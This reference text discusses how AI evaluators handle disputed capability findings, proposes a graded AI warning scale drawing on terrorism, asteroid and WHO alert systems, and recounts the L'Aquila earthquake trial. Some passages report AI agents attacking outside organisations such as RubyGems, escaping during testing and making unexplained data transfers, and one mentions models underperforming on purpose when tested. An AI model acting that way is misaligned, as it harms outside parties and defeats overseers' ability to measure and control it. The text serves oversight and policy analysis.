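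After the release, the developer is a lower priority. It can stop offering the model and hold back a stronger successor, and hosting sites can remove their copies, but none of this affects people who already have the weights. The evaluator should almost immediately warn those who protect the targets. These include software makers and national cyber agencies for hacking, and health authorities and companies that make DNA to order for biology. The DNA companies can then screen orders and customers more carefully.

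O'Brien and colleagues discuss a case like this, in which improvements to an openly available biological design tool make it much better at designing pathogens. They suggest that governments could track the progress and develop countermeasures gradually. This gradual response places the case in the middle column of the table, or even the right-hand one, where delaying publication helps little.

The decision to go public then depends mostly on whether ordinary people could act on the news. They can install updates if a downloadable model is good at hacking. But they can do very little about one that helps with biological viruses, and would-be attackers would learn from the news exactly which file to download. The evaluator therefore has good reason to share that model's name and details only with defenders for a long time. This secrecy makes it more important to tell several governments, because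 a single government could ignore the report without anybody noticing.

One advantage of open weights is that any competent evaluator can repeat the test without the developer's permission. This makes it harder for a false finding to go uncorrected or for a developer to hide a true one.

### A developer that disputes the finding

In September 2026, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company had not filed a formal incident report, though the AI Office knew about the matter and was in contact with OpenAI.

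Outsiders can't easily settle such a dispute. The researchers had the traces that the agents left behind, while OpenAI presumably had the agents' own logs. "Could not confirm" may mean that OpenAI searched thoroughly and found nothing, or that it hardly searched. The strongest argument for a coordinator with legal authority is that whoever decides needs the power to see the logs, and a private clearing house could only pass on what each side says.

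The AI Office formally has such powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. But lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says it is unclear whether the law extends to models that escape while a company is still testing them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to check.

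A disputed capability is easier to resolve than a disputed incident because a second evaluator can rerun the test. Until that happens, the first evaluator should send the government body both its finding and the developer's reply, and say which result would change its conclusion. A good objection, such as evidence that the model saw the test questions in training, should lower the stated probability that the model has the capability. An objection without evidence should neither lower that probability nor delay publication. If it could delay publication, developers would learn to object.

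Publishing findings worked quite well in 2026 when a company had stayed silent. OpenAI acknowledged the wiki episode the day after the researchers published their report, although, according to The Next Web, Reuters reported that its leaders had known for weeks. Within two weeks it had also announced an internal framework for faster reporting. The episode was easy to publish safely because an account of agents cluttering an old wiki gives an attacker almost nothing to use. A disputed finding about viruses would be much harder to publish safely, and an evaluator with such a finding needs a government body that will examine the evidence.

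## What should a warning scale for AI capabilities look like?

A warning scale for AI should grade the gap between what models can do and what existing safeguards and defences can stop. A scale that measured only capability would never go down, because nobody can withdraw a capability once it has spread. People lose interest in a warning that never falls. Earlier scales for terrorism, asteroids and epidemics had very different procedures for lowering the warning level, and some had no procedure for it.

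### The colour code for terrorism

In March 2002, six months after the 11 September attacks, the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the threat of terrorism: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). *Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007) found that the threat level never fell below yellow in the first five years. It rose to orange eight times, and none of those alerts ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell.

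The directive that created the scale defined risk as both the probability and the gravity of an attack, but gave no criteria for "high" or "severe". A government plan from January 2001 had described the intelligence that would trigger each level, so the vagueness was avoidable. The American Psychological Association pointed out that people understand such words differently and suggested separating probability from severity.

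The designers expected agencies and local officials to decide within a year what they would do at each alert level, but most had more pressing work and never did. Police in Phoenix went onto twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert but not for later ones. Polls in 2003 found that 73% of Americans could name the current level, but only 9% had changed their daily routines because of an alert.

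People also came to suspect that officials were changing the level for political reasons. In February 2003, with war in Iraq approaching, the administration lowered the level from orange to yellow so that it could return to orange when the war began instead of going to red, which would have meant closing public buildings. By August 2004, 40% of the public thought that increases were at least partly political. President Bush's approval rating rose by about three points on average after an increase. That doesn't show that anyone raised the level to gain approval, but officials had no good way to rebut the suspicion because there were no published criteria.

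In September 2003 the Department of Homeland Security decided to raise the level only on credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack. It broke its own rule after the London bombings of July 2005, when it raised the level for public transport even though its secretary said there was no specific, credible information about an attack in the United States. A month later it lowered the level because there was no specific threat.

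A task force reviewed the scale in 2009. According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), the scale worked reasonably well for emergency services but poorly for the public. Members complained that the level went up without any system for bringing it down, and they were evenly split on whether to keep a graded scale. If the department kept one, they wanted it to have three levels, and they wanted anyone who favoured keeping an alert in place to justify it.

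The department abolished the colours in 2011. AIN's *DHS simplifies threat warning system* (2011) noted that the national level had been yellow since 2006. The replacement had two kinds of alert, "elevated" and "imminent", each with an expiry date (Taylor, 2011, *USA transitions to National Terrorism Advisory System*). The change may have been an overcorrection. Alerts now required a specific and credible threat, and the department had issued none by December 2015, when it added a lower tier for more general warnings.

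### An asteroid that reached level 3

Astronomers rate asteroids on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of a collision with its energy. On 27 January 2025, the asteroid 2024 YR4, about 40 to 90 metres wide, reached level 3 because its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 had passed 1%. Only one asteroid had ever received a higher rating. The chance peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, fell below 0.3% two days later, and was almost zero by 24 February, when the rating was back at 0.

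It is normal for the probability of an asteroid impact to rise before it collapses. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line 100 Earth-widths long, with the Earth somewhere on it. If every point is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1%. Better observations shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths, and if the Earth is still on it, the chance is about 3%. Another night's observations shorten the line again, and the Earth is no longer on it. When 3% is the correct chance, the asteroid misses about 97 times in 100.

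According to the official description of level 3, new observations will most likely bring the asteroid down to 0. Astronomers had therefore predicted the fall, and calling the warning a false alarm would have been unfair. Passing a 1% chance of impact also led to a formal notice from the International Asteroid Warning Network and more observations, which were worth having even if the asteroid missed.

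AI evaluators could copy the wording and the early steps that take little effort, but they would find it harder to match the speed. Astronomers in several countries independently calculated the asteroid's orbit and improved their calculations within weeks, while a study of whether novices can do laboratory work with a model's help might take months. AI evaluators would also have to deal with commercial interests in their findings, which the astronomers did not.

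### The World Health Organization's second tier

For years the World Health Organization (WHO) had only one formal alarm, the "public health emergency of international concern". It declared one for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020. Many governments did little until 11 March, when the WHO's head called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal force under the organization's rules.

In June 2024, member states agreed to add a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency", which took effect in September 2025. It covers an infectious disease that is spreading widely between countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, causing substantial disruption and requiring a rapid, coordinated international response. For the first three conditions, a high risk is enough, so the WHO can declare a pandemic emergency before they occur.

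The new tier gives the strongest term a legal definition, but it adds a level at the top, and part of the problem in 2020 was that governments ignored the level below. They might now treat responding to an ordinary emergency as optional until the WHO declares the higher one.

Two features of the WHO's rules suit AI better than a volcanic scale does. The new definition compares the disease with the capacity to cope with it, and an emergency can end while the hazard remains. Although the virus was still circulating, the WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency on 5 May 2023, largely because most people had some immunity by then. The temporary recommendations that accompany an emergency also expire after three months unless the WHO renews them.

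### Why the scale has to measure a gap

Volcanic unrest usually subsides, and an observatory can then lower its alert level. An AI capability persists because other models soon acquire it, but defences can improve, which could be a reason to lower the warning level.

Suppose a model can break into 80% of the company networks that lack a certain update and none of the others. While half of all networks lack the update, the model can get into 40% of them. Six months later only 5% lack it, and the model can get into 4%. The model is as capable as before, but the danger is a tenth of what it was. Then a newer model arrives that can also break into 10% of the updated networks, and the figure jumps to 13.5%. If u is the share of networks without the update, s the success rate against them and t the success rate against the rest, then:

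**share exposed = us + (1 − u)t**

A capability scale tracks only s and t, which rise as models improve, but a scale of the gap tracks the whole sum, including u, so it can fall when u falls.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argued that setting limits on risk is more principled than setting them on capability. For example, a limit might be that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They still recommended relying mainly on capability thresholds for the time being, because risk is harder to estimate. AIGI (2025), an Oxford research group on AI governance, reported from an expert meeting that risk tiers should cover how a capability becomes a threat once a model is deployed, including what its users can do themselves.

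Estimating u is harder than estimating a model's success rate. Evaluators can measure the success rate in a laboratory, but they rarely know how many networks are behind on updates. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that two pilots using AI had identified and addressed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. This is good news, but nobody can tell how much the gap has narrowed without an estimate of how many vulnerabilities remain. A government that wants warnings lowered will have to fund surveys of its defences as well as tests of models.

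### AI scales proposed so far

The existing proposals grade different things. The OpenAI and Anthropic levels described earlier each cover the company's own models and the safeguards they need. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, grades ability in areas such as language but doesn't assess whether that ability is dangerous. It rated the best language models at roughly level 3, but that rating is now out of date.

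Other scales grade the harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used five levels of severity. Level 4 covers up to a million deaths, but also financial losses from $100 million. Few people would consider those equally serious, so putting both in one level would make it a poor guide to action. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has six levels, whose upper limits come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (each the sum of the two before it). The first four limits are 21, 714, 39,270 and about 3.5 million, so the steps grow from 34-fold between levels 1 and 2 to 89-fold between levels 3 and 4. A severity scale can help evaluators define "severe harm" in advance, but it can't replace a warning, because it leaves out how likely the harm is.

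Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, proposed six colours for dangers to humanity as a whole, modelled on the Torino scale for asteroids. Where nobody knows the probability, as with AI, the colour would depend on how much prevention is needed. This avoids inventing a probability, but it makes the scale circular if officials then use the colour to decide how much prevention is needed. Science 2.0's *A Torino Scale for Artificial Intelligence and What to Do With It* also proposed adapting the asteroid scale.

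The most official-looking proposal is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), published in the United States in November. Federal agencies and national laboratories would agree on hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with the safeguards each level requires. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. The proposal is modeled on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. Such categories are useful for deciding how thick a laboratory's walls should be, but not for deciding what a hospital should do this week.

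Mehta's plan for a government coordinator, which borrows from banking rules, comes closest to a scale whose levels can go down as well as up. Controls on developers would tighten when capabilities across the industry advance quickly and relax when progress slows. Mehta argues that rules are more likely to survive a change of government if they visibly relax. But slower progress doesn't make existing models safer, so evaluators would need a different reason to lower warnings to defenders.

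| Proposal | What it grades | What would lower the level |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | General ability | Harder tests |
| *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* | Size of the harm | A smaller estimate of the harm |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Probability, or the prevention needed | Less need for prevention |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Hazard of a model | Not specified |
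| Mehta | Pace of progress and exposure of each model | Slower progress or less exposure |

### An illustrative scale

The four-level scale below is an illustration created for this reference, and no institution uses it. It grades the chance that a gap is open. A gap is open if a model could cause severe harm, either through someone's misuse or on its own, and existing safeguards and defences would probably not stop it. Evaluators would define "severe" for each type of harm beforehand. They would assume that a safeguard doesn't work until somebody has tested it.

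The boundaries at 10% and 50% come from the invented figures in the biology example, where a private notice became worthwhile at 10% and a public alarm became better than a notice at 50%. A real institution would have to work out its own boundaries.

| Level | Evidence required | Lowest confidence grade |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Retest** | A 5–10% chance of an open gap, or a test that gave no clear answer | Low |
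| **2. Restrict** | A 10–50% chance | Low |
| **3. Defend** | More than a 50% chance | Medium |
| **4. Respond** | Severe harm is under way or likely within days | Low for the first week, then medium |

Confidence is low if the evidence comes from one team using one kind of test. It is medium if a second team has repeated the test, or a different kind of test has led to the same conclusion. It is high if there is also evidence from outside the laboratory, such as attacks that investigators have traced to a model.

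Under the cost–loss rule, an evaluator decides whether to act based on the probability alone. Level 3 departs from this rule by also requiring medium confidence, because a second test is often quick and a widely circulated warning is hard to take back. If the second test would take more than two weeks, the evaluator should act on the probability alone.

| Level | Who is told | What they are asked to do | Lapses after | Lowered when |
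|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Retest** | Whoever controls the model | Give access for a better test | 120 days | The chance falls below 5% |
| **2. Restrict** | They and a government body | Limit who can use the model and what it can reach; repeat the test | 90 days | A better test or tested safeguards bring the chance below 10% |
| **3. Defend** | Also those who protect the targets, and the public if it can act | Close the weaknesses; delay wider release | 60 days | Outside testers find that the chance is below 50% |
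| **4. Respond** | The same people, at once | Withdraw the model if possible; disconnect or protect the targets | 7 days | The harm has stopped and the route is closed |

The scale has no level called "safe" or "normal", because Japan regretted using the label "normal" after Mount Ontake erupted. A model without a warning is listed as having "no current warning".

Warnings at higher levels expire sooner, because a needless week at Level 4 does much more damage than a needless month at Level 1. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) gives another reason for short periods, quoting the alliance's view that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". On the expiry date, the evaluator must either renew the warning, with a published or recorded reason, or let it expire. A developer's refusal of a further test is reason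 enough to renew, because otherwise the developer could refuse tests until the warning expired.

The record should show why each warning was lowered or ended. An evaluator withdraws a warning if the finding was wrong, lowers it if the gap between the capability and the defences has narrowed, and marks it as lapsed if nobody has resolved the question. The record should also keep the capability finding after the warning ends, because a new way around the defences could reopen the gap.

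### Three cases on the scale

In the biology example, the flagged model has a 25% chance of being dangerous after one written test, which puts it at Level 2 with low confidence. The evaluator should send a private notice like the sample one. If the laboratory study then raised the chance to 84%, two kinds of test would indicate danger and the warning would go to Level 3. The evaluator would tell health authorities and companies that make DNA to order, but not the public. If the study lowered the chance to 6%, the warning would drop to Level 1. The evaluator could also lower the warning without any new finding about the model, if outside testers tried hard to get past the developer's filters and failed.

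Claude Mythos Preview would have started at Level 2 for hacking on 7 April 2026, when only Anthropic had evidence. AISI's results of 13 April added evidence from a second team, and Level 3 would then have been reasonable for small, weakly defended networks. This holds even though Anthropic had restricted the model to selected defenders, because defenders need time to prepare before attackers have such a model, and GPT-5.5 soon matched some of its results.

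Evaluators should review a warning when a developer plans to release a stronger model, as well as when the warning is due for renewal. In this case, a Level 3 warning from 13 April would have come up for renewal on 12 June. That would have been too late, because Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June and the government forced the company to take it down on 12 June.

The incident at AISI fits the scale less neatly. When staff noticed the strange data transfers on 28 July, they could not know how serious they were, and a low-confidence Level 4 would have been defensible for the hour it took to isolate the machines. After that, the danger was that agents in other people's tests would do the same. Similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic made a repeat likely, but AISI found no real-world harm, so the chance of severe harm was much lower than the chance of another incident. Level 2 with low confidence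 seems about right. Here "whoever controls the model" means the evaluators who run such tests, and AISI was asking them to restrict what models can reach when it advised them to justify internet access each time.

AISI made its incident report public, which goes beyond Level 2. This was right because such a report also holds an institution accountable. A scale should set the minimum number of people who hear about a danger, and institutions should never use it as an excuse to keep quiet about a mistake.

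### Fixed triggers or judgement

The colour code shows what can happen when officials choose a level without criteria. AI developers' levels also lack clear criteria. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons describes a real concern but can't be enforced consistently without numbers. Stelling and colleagues quote a level in Google's policy that a model reaches if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially as a result. This level can't serve as an early warning because a model reaches it only after the speed-up has happened.

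Fixed triggers also have problems, because a developer can aim just below a published score and a test can become too easy within months. Mehta suggests a compromise from banking, where regulators track how fast credit is growing relative to the economy and must respond publicly to the figure, but keep the final say. For AI, a test score could immediately set a provisional warning level, which the evaluator could change within a week by publishing a reason. Publishing the reason matters more than the deadline, because it lets others see whether departures from the rule always favour the same company.

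### One scale or several

A single national warning level is easy to remember but wasteful. Rural communities in the United States found the nationwide terrorism alerts confusing and expensive, and the 2009 task force wanted alerts for specific regions and industries. AI dangers vary even more, and a hospital IT department that can act on a warning about hacking can do nothing about a model that troubleshoots virology experiments.

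Too many ratings would also be useless. Rating ten leading models for three types of harm would produce 30 numbers, more than any minister will follow. One solution is to use the same four levels for every type of harm, but have Levels 1 and 2 rate a particular model, because its developer has to act. From Level 3, the rating would apply to the type of harm, because defenders care about the attack rather than which model was used. The public would then see at most three ratings, such as "Hacking: Level 3, medium confidence", and nobody should average them into one.

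### Who sets the level

Developers have the most evidence, but *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that developers may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. It says that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. Independent evaluators depend on developers for access. Governments can demand access, but the events of February 2003 show that they can adjust a warning level to suit their plans.

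*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. If the same officials rate a model and decide whether to ban it, they will be tempted to choose the rating that fits the decision.

A technical panel should probably set the warning level and leave bans to ministers, roughly as the volcanologist Papale wanted for eruptions. The panel needs a chair who can decide when members disagree. In July 2022, nine members of the WHO's mpox committee opposed declaring an emergency and six favoured it, but the WHO's head declared one. Whether or not the decision was right, the public knew who had made it and how the experts had split.

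A panel may be slow, and the developer may be the only one who knows about a danger in its first hours. Developers should therefore be able to raise the warning level immediately on their own evidence, but only the panel should be able to lower it.

### Should a level trigger action automatically?

Shapiro and Cohen blame much of the colour code's failure on the lack of agreed responses. They propose that the federal government negotiate measures for each level with states and companies before any alert. People who helped to choose the measures would trust them more and would know what to do. France already had a four-level plan that required specific security measures at each level, such as replacing litter bins with plastic bags. The security expert Schneier (2009) similarly argues in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* that an alert is ineffective if it frightens people without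 giving them anything to do.

The Mythos 5 dispute had no agreed response either. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to restrict access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

But severe automatic consequences discourage people from choosing the level that triggers them. American officials found ways to avoid red because it meant closing public buildings. If Level 3 automatically banned a model, every borderline finding would end up at Level 2. Minor, reversible steps should be automatic, such as giving access for another test or pausing a wider release for two weeks. For anything more disruptive, a named official should have to decide by a deadline. If the official doesn't respond, that should count as a refusal, which the official must explain.

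*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a similar separation for a hypothetical government-run AI project, with the threshold for reporting a capability set well below the threshold for pausing development, so that staff can report early without stopping the project. For emergencies, it suggests copying CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence that, in its first year, cut the time for reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A Level 4 warning would need a channel like that, since an email to a general inbox could easily go unread over a weekend.

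### Gaming, lobbying and lost detail

Developers could game any scale that depends on tests. They could train on the questions, submit a weak version of the model for testing, or make their safeguards strongest where they expect testers to look. Banks did something comparable when rules let them estimate risk with their own models. Regulators responded with a floor, so a bank's own models can't bring its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard method's figure. Mehta suggests that AI developers should likewise publish both their own figure and a standard one, so that outsiders can see the difference. Evaluators can also add private test questions and surprise retests. These measures do little against a model that underperforms on purpose, so a reassuring result from a model that recognises tests should never be enough to lower a warning.

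Lobbying is harder to prevent, and AI companies have far more money for it than the politicians of Mammoth Lakes did. Mehta recommends disclosing private meetings, making officials wait before they can work for a developer, and having staff who can check technical claims independently. Expiry dates stop a warning from lasting forever, but they also give lobbyists a date to work towards. Publishing the reason for every renewal and reduction would at least make it embarrassing to give in to lobbyists.

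A scale does hide detail. On the illustrative scale, hacking would have been at Level 3 in both April and December 2026, although models had become much better at it in between. A manager who read only the number, as New Zealand's emergency managers tended to do with volcanic bulletins, would think nothing had changed. So the evaluator should issue a new, dated warning whenever the advice changes, even if the level doesn't, and put the advice in the first sentence.

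The illustrative scale also looks more precise than it is. Nobody can yet distinguish a 45% chance of an open gap from a 55% one, though the first leads to a private notice and the second to a much wider warning. When a finding is this close to the threshold, the evaluator should say so, and recipients should prepare for the higher level if they can do so easily. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reports on an open letter in which more than 100 signatories said there was limited time left to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. A rough scale would be worth having if it got a hospital to update its systems within that time, provided that somebody checked afterwards whether the hospital had done it.

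## Why were the L'Aquila scientists convicted and then acquitted?

In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter because it held all seven responsible for falsely reassuring the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. Higher courts later found that only the official had done so. They cleared the scientists, who had given their views in a closed meeting, and upheld part of the official's conviction.

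### Tremors, radon and a threat of prosecution

L'Aquila is the capital of Abruzzo, a region of central Italy where an earthquake killed thousands of people in 1703. In January 2009 small tremors became more frequent there, and some schools sent their pupils outside. Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed* reports that the strongest tremors were about magnitude 2.5 until one reached 4.1 on 30 March.

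Meanwhile Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, was predicting earthquakes in the media. He based his predictions on measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock, sometimes in larger amounts before earthquakes. After the disaster, the Italian government asked an international commission to review how science could have helped. The commission's report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), counts at least two of Giuliani's predictions as false alarms, on 17 February and 30 March. The commission found no evidence that he gave the authorities a valid prediction of the L'Aquila earthquake.

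Giuliani's predictions still frightened many residents. Guido Bertolaso, who led the government's Civil Protection Department, announced that the state would prosecute him for disturbing the public peace. Nobody pursued the prosecution after the earthquake. About two years later, a judge sent seven other people to trial, accused of falsely reassuring residents.

### The meeting and the glass of wine

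Bertolaso also called a meeting of the Major Risks Commission, experts who advise the government on hazards. They met in L'Aquila on 31 March and concluded that there was no reason to consider a series of small tremors "a sure precursor of a strong event". This was correct, since such series are common in the area and most fade away.

Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, had given a television interview before the meeting. He said the scientific community had assured him there was no danger, because the tremors were continually discharging energy, and that the situation was favourable. He also suggested that people have a glass of wine. *Lessons Learned from L'Aquila Trial for Scientists' Communication* (2017) reports that at least two television stations and a newspaper presented these remarks the next morning as the scientists' own announcement. Some later accounts made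 a similar mistake. The Conversation's *L'Aquila earthquake scientists freed but political lessons remain*, for instance, says De Bernardinis spoke after the meeting, as if he were summing it up.

The idea about energy was wrong, because the tremors of early 2009 released too little to make a large earthquake noticeably less likely. An earthquake releases about 32 times as much energy as one a whole magnitude weaker, so it would take around 2,000 tremors of magnitude 4.1, or half a million of magnitude 2.5, to match one earthquake of magnitude 6.3. If anything, the tremors made a large earthquake more likely, because earthquakes tend to cluster, although Jordan and colleagues note that the chance of a large one typically stays below 1% a day even then.

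The scientists had a chance to correct the energy-discharge idea. According to *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six*, the volcanologist Franco Barberi asked the others at the meeting what they thought of it, and none of them replied. David Ropeik, who teaches and writes about risk, writes in Scientific American's *The L Aquila Verdict* that the scientists then left town without speaking to the public.

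Two stronger tremors shook the city, one late on 5 April and the other soon after midnight. Guido Fioravanti, whose father died that night, telephoned his mother after the first. He recalls in *K italskemu zemetreseni*, a collection of press reports for a law course, that his parents would have run outside on other occasions. This time "they repeated to themselves what the risk commission had said" and stayed in. At 3:32 a.m. a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck. It killed 309 people, injured about 1,500 and left 70,000 homeless, according to *The mechanism of disaster capitalism and the failure to build community resilience*.

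### What the charge was

Prosecutors accused the seven of causing death and injury through negligence, according to the trial court's judgment (Tribunale di L'Aquila, 2012). They alleged that the seven had made an "approximate, generic and ineffective" assessment of the risk and then given the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information. The charge listed 37 people who died and five who were injured. Prosecutors claimed that these people had stayed at home despite months of tremors solely because of the seven's conduct.

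The charge did not accuse anyone of failing to predict the earthquake. The prosecutor began by saying that everybody knows earthquakes can't be predicted (Shore, 2012, *But since the affairs of men rest still uncertain*). Vincenzo Vittorini, who lost his wife and daughter and led a group of bereaved families, agreed. He said the families had only wanted "clearer information on risks" so that they could decide for themselves what to do.

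The prosecutors based the duty to give such information on Italy's civil protection laws, which require the authorities to assess hazards, and on a law about how public bodies communicate. They also quoted the experts' statements, including one that a strong shock like that of 1703 was improbable in the short term but could not be absolutely excluded. An earthquake scientist would probably find this reasonable. But many other people take "improbable" to mean that it won't happen, the American writer David Wolman argued in an essay quoted in AFP's *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case* (2014).

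The charge was weaker where it accused the experts of contradicting themselves. Prosecutors presented two of the experts' statements as opposites, that earthquakes can't be predicted and that no prediction has a scientific basis, but these mean much the same thing. A better example would have been the conflict between either statement and De Bernardinis's claim that there was no danger, since nobody can rule out an earthquake if earthquakes can't be predicted.

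### How the courts connected words to deaths

Convicting someone of manslaughter for a reassurance requires both a general and an individual causal link. Such a reassurance must be able to make people give up a precaution they would otherwise take, and a particular victim must have heard it and stayed indoors because of it.

The prosecution called the anthropologist Antonello Ciccozzi to establish the general link. In *Il terremoto dell'Aquila e il processo alla Commissione Grandi Rischi*, Ciccozzi (2014) describes a local tradition of leaving the house after a severe shock. He argues that some residents gave it up because they had come to believe the pseudoscientific story that energy was draining away. They died because they stayed inside after two strong shocks and their houses then collapsed in a destructive earthquake.

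To link the defendants' statements to individual deaths, the court relied mostly on testimony from relatives and friends. Over 31 hearings from September 2011 to October 2012, many witnesses described what their families used to do after a tremor and what they did on the night of the earthquake. The judge considered each victim separately. IFLScience reports that the court found evidence that some victims had intended to leave but changed their minds after hearing De Bernardinis.

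The defence argued that nobody had proved a causal link between the reassurance and the deaths, according to Nature's *Italian seismologists cleared of manslaughter*. This objection was serious because people may have stayed in for other reasons, such as being tired or having grown used to tremors after three months. Even those who went outside at midnight might have been back in bed by half past three. Witnesses who had lost their families also knew how the night had ended, which may have made the reassurance seem more decisive than it was.

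The appeal judges took the objection seriously. By then the case concerned 29 deaths, according to Eos. *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* (Scientific American, 2014) reports that the judges acquitted De Bernardinis for 16 of them and convicted him for the other 13. They evidently thought that the proof had to come from each victim's own story, rather than from a general theory alone about how people respond to reassurance.

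In *Qualche considerazione sulla sentenza di Appello*, a commentary on the Supreme Court's reasons, Cavallo (2016), who is not a lawyer, argues that De Bernardinis should have been acquitted too, because any causal claim with a probability below 100% leaves some doubt by definition and so can't justify a conviction. By that standard, however, hardly anyone could be convicted on evidence about other people's motives. Criminal courts ask whether a reasonable doubt remains, and a court could find none in the case of someone who had always gone outside after a strong tremor but stayed in after hearing the interview.

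### Three judgments

| Court | Six scientists | De Bernardinis |
|---|---|---|
| Trial court, October 2012 | Six years in prison each | Six years in prison |
| Appeal court, November 2014 | Acquitted | Two years, suspended |
| Supreme Court, November 2015 | Acquittal upheld | Conviction upheld |

Marco Billi, the trial judge, sat alone and gave sentences two years longer than the prosecutors had requested, which he explained in a document of more than 900 pages. *The foundations of influencing policy and practice* quotes the finding that the experts' analysis was "superficial, approximate and generic" and that they had failed in their binding duties as public officials. Billi considered them especially guilty because they had knowingly and uncritically taken part in a "media operation" that Bertolaso had ordered. He thus treated the experts' discussion and De Bernardinis's reassurance as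 parts of a single act for which all seven were responsible.

The appeal judges separated the six scientists from De Bernardinis. They decided that the meeting had not met the legal requirements for a session of the Major Risks Commission, so the scientists did not have the commission's special duties towards the public. The defence had argued that informing the public was the job of the three civil protection officials at the meeting (De Bernardinis, the mayor and a regional councillor). Romolo Como, the prosecutor, called this a "discharge of responsibility" and said that the scientists were not "four mates in a bar" but an official commission. He had expected shorter sentences but not a complete acquittal of the six. Outside the courtroom, people shouted "shame" and said that the state had acquitted itself.

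Como had a point about the legal form of the meeting, because the residents of L'Aquila could not have known that it was legally deficient, and the authorities had presented it as a way to tell them everything scientists knew about the tremors. But the appeal court had a second, better reason for acquitting the scientists, which was that their analysis was broadly correct and someone else had said the words that misled people.

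On 20 November 2015, five Supreme Court judges confirmed the result. *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good* (Cartlidge, 2015) calls their deliberations lengthy, and Cavallo says they took ten hours. In their reasons, published the following March, the judges wrote about the scientists that the trial court had tried to put a straitjacket on the process of finding things out. They said experts must be completely free to explore a question among themselves, and that a scientist's responsibility to society begins when the work becomes public.

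The Supreme Court was much stricter about communication. The judges wrote that informing the public about a danger is part of protecting people, so an authority that does it must be open, scientifically correct and unambiguous. De Bernardinis's interview met none of these requirements. It was wrong about the science, and "no danger" left people no reason to take precautions.

The only ruling on the state's own liability was fairly limited. Of the 68 civil parties, mostly bereaved relatives and survivors, 53 also claimed damages from the prime minister's office. The trial court found the state liable for failing to supervise all seven defendants. According to Cavallo, the higher courts kept this finding only for De Bernardinis.

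### Was science on trial?

Thousands of scientists signed petitions supporting the defendants, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science condemned the charges. They thought the court was punishing experts for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. Shore, a physicist at the University of Pisa, called this view well intentioned but misguided and misinformed. Ropeik also insisted that the case was about poor communication. He blamed De Bernardinis for what he said, the scientists for leaving a non-seismologist to speak for them, and the government for holding such a meeting without making anyone responsible for explaining the results.

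The text of the charge and the one conviction upheld on appeal support Shore and Ropeik. Courts that wanted to punish a failed prediction would have had little reason to clear the seismologists and convict the man who gave the interview.

The scientists' defenders have a better argument about the first judgment. In *The l'Aquila trial*, Cocco, Cultrera and colleagues conclude that the judge misused data to suggest that a large earthquake could have been predicted from them. If so, the judge brought prediction back into a case that was supposed to be about something else. They add that the reassurance came neither from the experts' meeting nor from the reports of Italy's National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology (INGV), where two of the defendants worked. The date of the interview supports them, because De Bernardinis gave it before the meeting and so could not have been summarising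 what was said there. Cavallo cites the Supreme Court's remark about a straitjacket as a sign that its judges also thought the trial court had, to some extent, put science itself on trial.

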